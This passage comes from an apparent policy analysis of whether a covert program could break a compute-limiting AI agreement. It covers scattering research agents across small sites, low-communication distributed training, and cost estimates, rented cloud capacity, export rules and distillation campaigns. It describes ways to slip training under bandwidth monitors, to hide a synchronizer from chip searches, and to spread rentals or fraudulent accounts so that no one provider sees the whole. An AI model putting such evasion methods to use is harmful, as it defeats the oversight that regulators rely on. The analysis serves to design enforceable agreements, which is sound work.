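People might miss some mistakes even if they had time to look. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated safety research could contain systematic errors that neither humans nor agents notice, because much of the work has no clear test of success. The same could happen in other research of that kind. More sites would then produce more output but not more knowledge, and the few people able to judge the work would limit the whole program as much as they would at a single large site.

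Agents' abilities also vary widely between research tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI found its agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of tasks involving complex inference code. Monitoring experiments is therefore one of the easier jobs to hand to an agent at a remote site.

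### Experiments that fit on a small site

The experiments by Chen, Wen and Kirchner needed little hardware. Their models had between 2 and 7 billion parameters, and a team of five agents could keep at most five H200s busy with training. Running the 150 methods for one fault took about 75 chip-hours. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, although these too were far smaller than frontier models.

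Even experiments this small need chips that the agents also use. A site with 16 H100s that runs the full DeepSeek-R1 has none left for training, while the compressed version would leave eight for experiments. Without compression, some sites would have to run agents while others ran experiments, and they would send code and results to each other as text.

Few public figures show how laboratories divide their research computing between agents and experiments. Inference cost about $4 an hour for each agent in this study. Owen and Bye's agents used 3,000 GPU-hours worth thousands of dollars, or between one and a few dollars an hour per chip. If H200s cost about the same, each agent's inference and its experiments cost similar amounts. That comparison is rough because the $4 is a retail price, but it weakens the claim that running research agents is mostly inference. Inference can still be a large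 expense, and Udinmwen reports that some top researchers run up coding-agent bills of as much as $23,000 a day.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) traced 36 pretraining innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 to the papers that introduced them, then estimated how much total computation each one's experiments used and how powerful the hardware was. About half would still have been possible under a limit of eight H100s. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was developed on a machine with eight chips of a much older generation.

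Research that needs little computation can still need a large cluster. A quarter of the innovations needed a negligible amount of computation, usually because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and didn't require training a full model. Some still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for training on many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s because its developers had to test it on a large cluster. A network of small sites can't replace such a cluster, however many chips it has in total.

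Barnett's numbers probably understate how much computing power research needs. They leave out failed experiments and most of the later work to confirm that an idea works in larger models. They also cover only pretraining innovations that open developers used. But the researchers in his sample had plenty of hardware and little reason to limit their use of it, so some could have managed with less.

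The requirements are also growing. Among innovations that used significant computation, the amount rose about 2.5-fold a year, while hardware capacity rose about 2.1-fold. Barnett calculates that if this continues, the median innovation in 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ operations. At an H100's peak speed, that many operations would take about 12 days on 1,000 chips, 116 days on 100, and two years on 16.

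A dispersed program could reduce that delay, because these totals add up every experiment in a paper, and an organizer could send separate experiments to separate sites. With 10,000 chips working at once, the experiments would finish in little more than a day. But a site has to accommodate the largest single experiment, and we can't tell from the totals how large that is.

Training a model normally takes considerably more memory than running it, so a site that can barely hold a model usually can't train it. In another test, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the larger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on a safety audit, against 72% for the model that Anthropic released. The method behind that version used only about 2,400 training examples, but every attempt involved training a frontier-sized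 model.

### Does progress depend on large experiments?

Many arguments about automated research concern a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI algorithms ever faster without more chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, calls the need for computing power one of the strongest objections to this scenario. If progress requires large experiments, adding AI researchers will eventually achieve little without more hardware to test their ideas.

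Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, summarize the opposing case. More or better thinking can replace some computing, because researchers can design experiments more carefully, choose the most promising ones and run them at a smaller scale. To find out which side the record supports, they built a model of how research improves algorithms:

Rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

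Here A is the quality of current algorithms, K is the computing available for experiments, and L is the amount of research labor, human or AI. The constant θ sets overall productivity. The exponent φ determines whether new ideas become easier or harder to find as algorithms improve. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for the waste when many researchers work in parallel. If λ were 0.7, for example, 625 times as much research effort would produce only about 90 times as much progress.

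The function F combines computing and labor, and the dispute is about how well one can replace the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, labor can make up for scarce computing, and an explosion is possible if φ + λ is greater than 1. When σ is below 1, computing eventually limits progress no matter how many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require φ itself to be greater than 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible because human researchers alone could then have caused one.

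One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and labor, uses spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. The resulting σ of 2.58 means that computing and labor can easily replace each other.

A second version of the model gives the opposite answer. It assumes that researchers need experiments near the scale of the latest models, and these experiments have become more expensive as models have grown. The estimate of σ is then −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are no use without extra frontier experiments.

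Neither estimate is strong. Both rest on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing for most of those years, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it implies that the number of possible frontier experiments never changed.

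In the first version, only the total amount of computing matters, so a program with 10,000 H100-equivalents would lose little by dispersing them, apart from the lower efficiency of the smallest sites. In the second, a small site can contribute only if small experiments reliably predict what happens at large scale.

Whitfill and Wu give the example of researchers who can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth the size of a frontier training run. If a frontier run used all 1.4 million H100-equivalents of xAI's Colossus 2, an experiment a thousandth the size would occupy 1,400 for the same length of time. The experiment would take 1.4 times as long at a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents, 14 times as long at a site with 100, and almost 90 times as long at a site with 16. A covert program with all 10,000 of its H100-equivalents at a single site would already have less than a hundredth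 of Colossus 2's capacity, and dispersal would add to that disadvantage.

Some economic models put the importance of computing between these extremes. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives computing about two-thirds of the weight in producing research and labor about one-third. With those weights, computing limits reduce the returns to additional AI researchers about threefold, which makes them too low for progress to keep accelerating by itself. A covert program might still make worthwhile progress, since it could violate an agreement without achieving self-sustaining acceleration.

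*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) studies the computing needed to run automated researchers but deliberately leaves out the computing they need for experiments, so it is easy to misread as support for dispersal. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats inference, experiments and training new models as separate possible bottlenecks. That division is more useful for assessing small sites, because inference is the easiest of the three to disperse.

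Recent evidence from the laboratories is mixed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI is automating some parts of the work while humans remain involved. A computing bottleneck would produce this result, but so would slow human review. In November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress. Both reports could be right, since agents could be making a real contribution without yet changing the overall pace.

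All of these laboratories have enormous clusters, so their experience can't show how research would go without one. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they achieve. A version that limited each experiment to 16 or 100 chips but left the total budget unchanged would come closest to testing what a dispersed program could do.

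## Can results from scattered sites be gathered to train a better model?

Scattered sites can pool their results to train a better model, but some results are much easier to pool than others. Findings and code take up almost no space. Rollouts and other model-written training text add up to gigabytes or a few terabytes. Weight updates for a large model can exceed a terabyte each before compression. Reinforcement learning already works across several regions on a model with a trillion parameters. Pretraining over the internet has worked with about 20 sites at a time, and estimates for hundreds or thousands of sites are extrapolated from small experiments.

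### Findings, rollouts and weights

Sites can share findings and code as easily as agents did on the forum described earlier. But a finding doesn't make the agents themselves more capable until someone uses it to train a model.

Rollouts and synthetic data (text that a model generates for training) take more space, but an ordinary connection can still carry them. DeepSeek's public service generated 168 billion tokens a day on about 1,800 chips. At the same rate, the 10,000 H100-equivalents in the running example would generate about 930 billion tokens a day, or 1.9 TB of text. If 100 sites shared the work, each would upload about 19 GB a day, averaging less than 2 Mbit/s. The site collecting it all would need about 170 Mbit/s, which many home connections can supply.

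Moving the model's weights between sites is the hard part. A full copy of DeepSeek-R1 takes up 1.34 TB at two bytes per weight, a common precision in reinforcement learning systems. The kind of training determines how often the weights have to move and between which sites.

### How reinforcement learning works across many sites

Reinforcement learning suits scattered sites because most of the work is inference. It runs as a loop:

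1. A training site sends the current weights to the rollout sites.
2. The rollout sites produce scored rollouts and send them back as text.
3. The training site updates the weights, and the loop starts again.

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reported the first globally distributed run of this kind with a 32-billion-parameter model. Outside contributors produced the rollouts on their own machines, and a trusted central cluster did the training. In each round, the contributors made 4,096 attempts, 16 at each of 256 mathematics and coding problems. The cluster used these to update the model eight times, then sent out the new weights.

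The 62 GB of weights took 14 minutes on average to reach every contributor. Contributors kept working with older weights in the meantime, so the cluster learned from attempts by a version of the model that was two rounds out of date. In earlier tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, delays of up to four rounds did no visible harm. The cluster's part of each round took about 22 minutes, so most of the transfer time overlapped with that work.

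The model improved only a little. Its score rose from 76.6% to 78.8% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and from 66.1% to 67.8% on a coding test, while it became slightly worse at following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues point out that their starting model had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which left less to gain. Their run is good evidence that the logistics work, but it gives only weak support to the idea that scattered rollouts can make a model much better.

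### Why the updates have become so small

Sending the full weights every round would be impractical for a much larger model on an ordinary connection. In 2026, several groups found that they could avoid this because each update changes very few of the weights that the rollout sites use.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that about 99% of the weights stay the same. The trainer adjusts nearly every weight, but by tiny amounts, and rollout sites store each weight with only about eight significant binary digits. A change therefore shows up only if it is larger than roughly 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.01 would have to change by about 0.00004, while a typical update changes it by about 0.000003. The trainer keeps a more precise copy, where small changes add up until they are large enough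 to send.

In a live run over the public internet with 7-billion-parameter models, Miahi and Belilovsky sent an average of 108 MB per update instead of 14 GB, a 130-fold reduction. The rollout sites could reconstruct the new weights exactly, so the smaller updates did not reduce quality.

Others have had similar results. Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *AuroraRL*, cut the transfer 79-fold for an 8-billion-parameter model. They trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters in up to four regions across North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific, and came within 9% of the speed of an ideal single data center. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports a reduction of about a hundredfold. In *ECHO-2* (2026), rollout sites instead pass the weights along to each other, and the operator chooses how much delay to accept. It trained models of up to 32 billion parameters about as well as strong conventional systems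 did.

The table applies these savings to one round of training. The first column of figures uses the model and batch size from INTELLECT-2. The second assumes a model the size of R1 and 4,096 coding sessions of 236,500 tokens each, the length of the long session described earlier.

| What travels in one round | 32 billion parameters | 671 billion parameters | Time for the larger model at 100 Mbit/s |
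|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts from all sites together | Under 0.3 GB | About 2 GB | About 3 minutes |
| Full weights, to each site | 62 GB | 1,342 GB | 30 hours |
| Changed weights only, to each site | 0.5 to 0.8 GB | 10 to 17 GB | 14 to 23 minutes |

The last row is based on the assumption that savings of 79-fold to 130-fold, which the researchers measured on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, also apply to larger ones. They probably do, at least roughly. In *NeMo-DCR*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that only 0.6% to 1.2% of the weights changed at each step in six open models of different sizes. Sending a full trillion-parameter model between two of Amazon's cloud regions takes 87.5 minutes. When Jiang and colleagues sent only the changes, the transfer was 12 to 40 times faster, even in tests where 3% to 5% of the weights changed.

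Sending only the changed values doesn't always save much. Some developers use LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) found that about 61% of the added weights changed at every update, so sending only those saved just 16%. However, the whole update was only 139.5 MB, and a different kind of compression reduced it to 2.3 MB with comparable accuracy.

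At least one company has trained a commercial product using reinforcement learning spread across regions. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model with 1.04 trillion parameters, built from the openly available Kimi K2.5. According to Ruan and colleagues, the training job used AI chips in three regions and ordinary processors in four more, because no single region could host all of it, and it kept running through partial outages. Those sites were part of large commercial data centers, so Composer 2 is evidence that distance is no longer a barrier at this scale, but little evidence of how well hundreds of tiny sites would do.

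All of these systems update the weights in one place. Miahi and Belilovsky also tried splitting the updates among four trainers, which worked separately for four or eight steps before combining their changes. The resulting models were about as good as those from ordinary training, but the largest had 7 billion parameters, and all the tasks were mathematics problems. Training could become unstable when the trainers worked separately for longer, because the rollouts came from a shared model that no longer matched any trainer's own version.

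### How sites can pretrain a model together

Pretraining is harder to disperse because all of it is training. The main technique is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site starts with the same weights and trains its own copy on its own data for a set number of steps, H. It then works out how far its weights have moved. A server, or the sites themselves, average these movements:

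Average change = (1/M) × Σ (shared starting weights − site's weights after H steps)

The sum runs over all M sites. A second optimizer then updates the shared weights, treating the average as if it were a gradient. It also carries over some momentum from earlier rounds, which works much better than just averaging the sites' weights. Every site starts the next round from the new weights.

With H set to 30, the sites exchange data one-thirtieth as often as in ordinary training. Compression makes each exchange smaller, and a later version called Streaming DiLoCo sends the model in pieces while training continues. But the longer the sites work separately, the more their copies of the model diverge, and the less useful the averaged model becomes.

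The largest real test so far is Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that participants pretrained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave at any time, and an automatic scoring system chose which updates to include. Each round used updates from at most 20 participants, with an average of 16.9. Each participant was expected to have at least eight B200 chips, whose combined peak speed is about that of 18 H100s. Even the smallest sites would therefore have been slightly above the draft agreement's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents.

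Each round had 20 minutes of local training and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips spent 94.5% of their time computing. An earlier internet run, INTELLECT-1, reached 82.1% with a model one-seventh the size. Most of the improvement came from compression. Each participant sent only the largest one in 64 values, rounded to two bits, which made the update more than 146 times smaller. Participants added what they hadn't sent to their next update, so small changes weren't lost.

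But the communication figures are hard to reconcile. Each update is about 2 GB with these settings, so a participant collecting updates from 19 others would download about 38 GB. That would take about ten minutes at the stated limit of 500 Mbit/s. The limit may have applied to each chip rather than each participant, in which case a site would have needed several gigabits per second. A central server could reduce the bandwidth needed by averaging the updates first and sending each site a single result.

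The finished model, Covenant-72B, was respectable but dated. It beat Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model with nearly twice as much training data, on two of seven tests, including a broad knowledge test (67.1% against 65.6%). It trailed on the other five, slightly on some and clearly on others. Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, roughly half the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ for pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took more than 100 times as many.

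A network of many sites also has to cope with slow or broken machines. In the original DiLoCo, every site waits for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this wait by letting each group of chips train at its own pace. Each group sends pieces of its model to a central synchronizer, which waits for a short grace period and then combines whatever has arrived, giving more weight to groups that have processed more data. A group that drops out can rejoin by copying the current state from another group.

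With eight groups, this method matched ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion parameters. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year, the eight groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for conventional training that can drop broken machines. The real experiments used only about a thousand chips. For an agreement, the main implication is that shutting down one site might not stop a dispersed training run. Shutting down the synchronizer would matter more, but it needs only ordinary processors, so a search for AI chips might miss it.

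### Would a bandwidth limit stop low-communication training?

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested whether DiLoCo could get past a limit on traffic between machines. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model as before, first in the ordinary way and then with DiLoCo, which exchanged updates only once every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The monitor still detected the DiLoCo run because each exchange produced a burst of 150 to 200 MB per second, far above the proposed limit of 1 MB per second.

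The test used only a basic version of DiLoCo and four chips. Stronger compression would narrow the gap. Covenant-72B's updates are about 2 GB, so uploads alone would average about 1.6 MB per second if spread evenly over a round. That is slightly above the proposed limit, and the same compression on a smaller model would bring the rate below it.

Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem for this kind of limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that both reinforcement learning and LoRA may escape the limit, and update sizes measured by other researchers support the warning. At 1 MB per second, the 108 MB update for a 7-billion-parameter model would take less than two minutes to send. For a model of R1's size, an update of 10 to 17 GB would take roughly three to five hours, which would slow training badly but not prevent it.

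A bandwidth limit could help stop the owner of a declared cluster from secretly contributing it to a larger training run, but it would not address undeclared sites.

### What would dispersed pretraining cost?

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates the cost of pretraining large models at sites that each stay within the draft agreement's threshold. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the draft, and the paper treats dispersed training as a loophole to close. Its simulator counts the operations that all the chips perform and multiplies them by an efficiency factor, η:

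Effective compute = raw compute × η

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

Effective compute is the amount a single cluster would need for the same training. Each part of η is a number between 0 and 1 that represents one kind of loss.

- **η_H** is the loss from letting sites train separately for H steps. It costs about 2% to 10%.
- **η_comp** is the loss from compressing updates. Rahman sets it at 0.99, a loss of 1%, based on Covenant-72B.
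- **η_rep** is the loss from averaging many copies that have learned from different data. It ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15 and is the largest loss in most cases.
- **η_act** applies only when several sites share one copy of the model and have to compress the intermediate results they pass to each other.

For any amount of computation, there is a most efficient balance between model size and training data. Small sites can't hold a very large model, so a dispersed program would have to train a smaller one on far more data than is efficient. Rahman therefore also adjusts for the quality of the finished model by estimating how much computation a single cluster would need to train an equally good model at the most efficient balance.

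The table gives the cheapest arrangement the simulator found for each target, assuming 100 Mbit/s per site and up to about two years of training. The costs are for hardware only.

| Effective compute, in operations | Sites | Hardware cost | Well-balanced training for an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (the draft agreement's limit) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ (as for DeepSeek-V3) | 7 | $6.3 million | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
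| 10²⁵ | 34 | $30.7 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (as for GPT-4) | 101 | $91.3 million | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (as for Llama 3.1) | 625 | $441.3 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 6.6 × 10²⁵ (as for GPT-5) | 2,880 | $2.32 billion | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.80 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

At 10²⁵ operations, dispersed training costs about three times as much as training in one place. A company would find that unattractive, but a government could easily afford it. Increasing effective compute tenfold, to 10²⁶ operations, takes almost 140 times as many sites and costs more than 120 times as much. The finished model improves only as much as it would with about three times as much well-balanced training.

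Slow connections also greatly increase the number of sites needed and the cost. For the same 10²⁵ operations, the simulator gives 16 sites and $12.9 million at 1 Gbit/s, 168 sites and $118.6 million at 30 Mbit/s, and 3,082 sites and $2.79 billion at 10 Mbit/s.

The row with 625 sites has as many sites as the most scattered layout in the running example, and almost the same total capacity. Rahman's sites have more memory than sixteen H100s, which a threshold based only on computing speed would allow. According to the simulator, such a network could match the effective compute behind Llama 3.1 in about two years. The resulting model would be about as good as one given a third as much well-balanced training. The chips could not run research agents during those two years.

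### How far to trust the estimates

The lower rows of the table rely heavily on extrapolation. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model. The simulator applies them to models 10 to 300 times larger and to up to 250 times more copies. Results are especially uncertain when sites share a copy. With eight sites per copy and more pessimistic assumptions about compression, the quality-adjusted result for 2,000 sites falls by 49%.

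Some assumptions favor the covert program. The simulator assumes that the program has all the fresh training data it needs and that every site finishes each round on time, although the largest runs would need more text than developers have so far gathered from the open web. The two-year limit is also generous, because it assumes an agreement has slowed progress elsewhere. Without that slowdown, a run lasting much longer than about four and a half months would fall behind one that started later with better hardware and algorithms and more money. Rahman calculates that even six-month runs could far exceed the legal thresholds.

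Other assumptions may underestimate the program. Rahman describes most of the extrapolations as pessimistic, and Covenant-72B performed better than the original version of the simulator assumed. The quality adjustment also overstates the harm from moderate overtraining, because developers often choose to overtrain a smaller model so that it costs less to run.

The evidence is strongest for the first two rows, which use two and seven sites. Covenant-72B used more sites than either, and the two-site model, at 91 billion parameters, would be only slightly larger than Covenant-72B. Designers should assume that a covert program could break the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations without any site exceeding 16 H100-equivalents. The estimate for 34 sites goes a little beyond what anyone has tried. The estimates for hundreds or thousands of sites could be wrong by a large factor in either direction.

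Rahman concludes that dispersed training could produce models as capable as those at today's frontier, but the paper's own quality adjustment doesn't support this. Even the $3.8 billion network would produce a model equivalent to one given about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations of well-balanced training, the estimated amount used for GPT-4, released in 2023. Better algorithms would now get more from the same computation, but a laboratory with a large cluster would have them too.

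### One training site fed by many small ones

An organizer could avoid most of these losses by building one larger site for training and using the small ones for research and rollouts. In the INTELLECT-2 run, the rollout machines performed about 4.5 times as many operations as the training cluster. A program with 10,000 H100-equivalents that divided its capacity in the same ratio would have about 1,800 at the training site and 8,200 at the small ones. The training site might need fewer, because a chip often performs fewer operations per second in inference than in training.

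This arrangement gives inspectors a larger site to look for. At 1,800 H100-equivalents, the site would be more than 100 times the draft's declaration threshold and so a clear violation. Closing it would stop the agents from improving, even if every small site kept running. But by Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate, it would still be too small for satellites to find reliably.

The training site could also become smaller over time. Jaghouar and colleagues expect rollouts to take up a growing share of the work as models attempt harder problems. If all attempts at a problem fail or all succeed, they provide no training signal, and more rollouts are needed. An organizer could also use a smaller site by accepting slower training. With 100 H100-equivalents instead of 1,800, a round that took 22 minutes would take more than six hours.

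Pretraining needs a different calculation, because it has no rollouts to send to other sites. If dispersal triples the cost of 10²⁵ operations, a single site could do the same job with about $10 million of hardware, or roughly 200 chips running for two years. That site would be easier to run than 34 scattered ones and much too small for satellites to pick out reliably. An organizer willing to wait two years would have little reason to disperse the training, unless inspectors had a good way of finding sites with a few hundred chips.

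Even if training has to be concentrated, much of the argument for dispersal still holds. Research agents, small experiments and rollouts could all stay at small sites, and by the INTELLECT-2 ratio these would account for about four-fifths of the program's computing. But the program couldn't train a better model for its agents without a site that clearly breaks the rules. Until it had such a site, its agents would be limited to the best model it had already obtained, and could improve only through better tools and instructions.

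Findings from scattered sites could still be valuable. The draft agreement allows monitored training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and a better algorithm produces a better model from the same number of operations. A government could develop algorithms at hidden sites and then use them in a declared facility, within the legal limit. Inspectors who only counted operations there would not detect this.

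## Could the work run on rented computing capacity?

Some of the work could run on rented capacity, and a small program could probably rent what it needs without anyone noticing. Renting removes the need for a secret building because the chips sit in the provider's data centers, which inspectors may already know about. But it leaves records with the provider and lets the provider stop the work. An agreement then depends more on noticing misuse of known data centers than on finding hidden sites.

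### What providers can see

A customer can either rent chips from a cloud provider and run its own software on them, or buy access to a hosted model, which another company runs and customers reach over the internet.

Rented chips can run agents, experiments and training, but the customer has to supply the model and can only use models whose weights it can obtain. Hosted models include the strongest ones, whose developers don't release the weights. A program that used a hosted model for its agents would still need chips for any experiments that train other models, so it would probably rent chips as well, and neither provider would see all of the work.

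| | Provider of rented chips | Provider of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The account holder, and its owners if the provider asks | The account holder, and the network address behind each request |
| Payment | Cards, bank accounts and billing addresses | The same |
| Volume | Number and type of chips, hours of use, data sent in and out | Number of requests and tokens |
| Timing | When the chips are running and how busy they are | When each request arrives |
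| Content | Usually nothing, unless the provider inspects the customer's machines | Prompts and answers, including any code or logs that an agent sends |

Resellers weaken both columns, because the provider may know only the reseller.

A chip provider can also measure the traffic between machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's tests, described earlier, suggest that a provider can often use these measurements to distinguish ordinary training from inference. The provider couldn't tell from them whether the inference served a research agent or a customer-service chatbot.

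### From hidden sites to known customers

Renting falls mainly under the task of keeping monitored chips from prohibited uses. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to remain feasible even when a violation needs little computing, unlike the search for hidden capacity. An agreement is therefore easier to enforce against a covert program that rents from a monitored data center than against one that uses hidden chips. However, their analysis covers only technical feasibility and leaves out legal and commercial obstacles, which matter a great deal when the chips belong to a company with thousands of paying customers.

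At $2 an hour per chip, renting the 10,000 H100-equivalents in the running example would cost $480,000 a day, or about $175 million a year. That total would be hard to hide from anyone who could see all of it. But if 100 providers each supplied 100 chips, each would receive about $1.75 million a year, an unremarkable sum for an AI company to spend, and someone would have to combine the providers' records to see the whole program.

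Few draft agreements deal directly with rented computing capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that only two, by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Miotti and colleagues, would require compute providers to check who their customers are. Five would require reports on how computing is used. Only the draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict cloud access for countries outside the agreement.

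Without that restriction, a government that refused to join could rent from data centers in member countries. It is harder to police someone in a member country who rents from a cloud in a country outside the agreement, because inspectors have no right to see the provider's records. The draft would also control exports of AI chips, which would limit how much capacity such clouds could add.

### Customer checks and remote-access law

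The United States has gone furthest toward regulating rented AI chips, although it aims to restrict China and certain other countries, not AI research in general. Until recently, its export controls covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. The Commerce Department concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that the controls did not apply to providing computing over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

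That changed on November 19, 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The bureau administers export controls for the Commerce Department. Its interim rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to an overseas data center if the supplier knows that the center will provide significant computing to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. Chip exporters and data centers have to investigate their customers, including indirect owners. The bureau says the rule is meant to cover computing power for running advanced models (inference) as well as training them.

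How well such a rule would work against dispersed use depends on its details. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of peak computing speed in US export rules. For an earlier rule, Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equated 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end AI chips. At that rate, 12 million TPP is about 760 chips, nearly 50 times the draft agreement's declaration threshold.

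The limit applies to a single data center or to several "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. One operator with many small facilities may therefore have to add them together. In the running example, sites of 1,000 H100-equivalents would each exceed the limit, while sites of 100 would each be far below it and would exceed it only if they counted as linked. The definition seems to fit a cloud company that manages its facilities as one system better than it fits unrelated providers that share a customer. To cover unrelated providers, an agreement would have to count each customer's computing across all of them.

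The rule also requires a data center's owner or operator to get a license if the center starts serving restricted companies above the limit after the sale, so checking customers once isn't enough. Centers that were already providing such services have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. The bureau is accepting comments until January 19 and could still revise the rule.

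The *Remote Access Security Act*, a U.S. House bill before Congress, would broaden the Commerce Department's powers by letting it regulate remote access itself, instead of working through the export or transfer of chips. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, when the Secretary of Commerce finds that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. This definition could cover chips inside the United States. The department would still have to write the rules.

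The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to *Remote Access Security Act*, a page on the bill tracker The Lobby. The bill then went to the Senate's banking committee and is still pending.

Other measures are narrower:

- **Chips sold to China.** A rule in the Federal Register (2026) from January allows some exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200. The recipient has to screen its own remote users and keep out unauthorized ones.
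- **Voluntary reports.** IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes the Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June. It would allow cloud providers to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department but wouldn't require them to.
- **Hosted models.** Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reported on an October bill that would have a federal agency advise developers on stopping the mass extraction of their models' abilities.

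None of these would identify every customer who rents enough chips to run research agents. The November rule comes closest, but it is based on where a company has its headquarters. A global agreement would also have to deal with violators from its own member countries, and the location of their headquarters would not help identify them.

### Restricted companies renting chips abroad

Before November's rule, Chinese companies rented large numbers of advanced chips in other countries. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which focuses on competition with China, describes two cases in a 2026 report based partly on press accounts. Alibaba was reportedly training its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centers. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was reportedly using the company Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion.

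The committee treats this as a gap in the law rather than as smuggling. The law may be less clear than that, since Morrison Foerster notes that the new rule contains "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier arrangements like this.

Neither case looks much like the dispersal that worries agreement designers. By peak speed, 36,000 B200s equal about 81,000 H100s, more than 100 times the new rule's limit. The committee also found that Chinese companies used foreign data centers to train their most advanced models and relied largely on domestic chips for less demanding inference. If the argument for dispersal is right, the opposite should happen, with inference spreading to outside sites first. But these companies had no reason to hide the size of their rentals, so their choices are weak evidence of what a covert program would do.

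The ByteDance case does suggest that a large jump in a provider's hardware could be a useful signal. The planned hardware was worth about 25 times as much as everything Aolani had reportedly owned before the deal. A chip seller or regulator could notice growth like that from orders and accounts, without examining any customer's work. The signal would disappear if the same demand were spread thinly over many established providers.

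### Mass extraction through fraudulent accounts

The best-documented case of dispersed use involves hosted models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude for distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers that spread requests over many accounts and several cloud platforms. One reseller's network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

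The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts with each other.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What linked the accounts to it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronized traffic, shared payment methods, and request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
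| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fit its public product plans |

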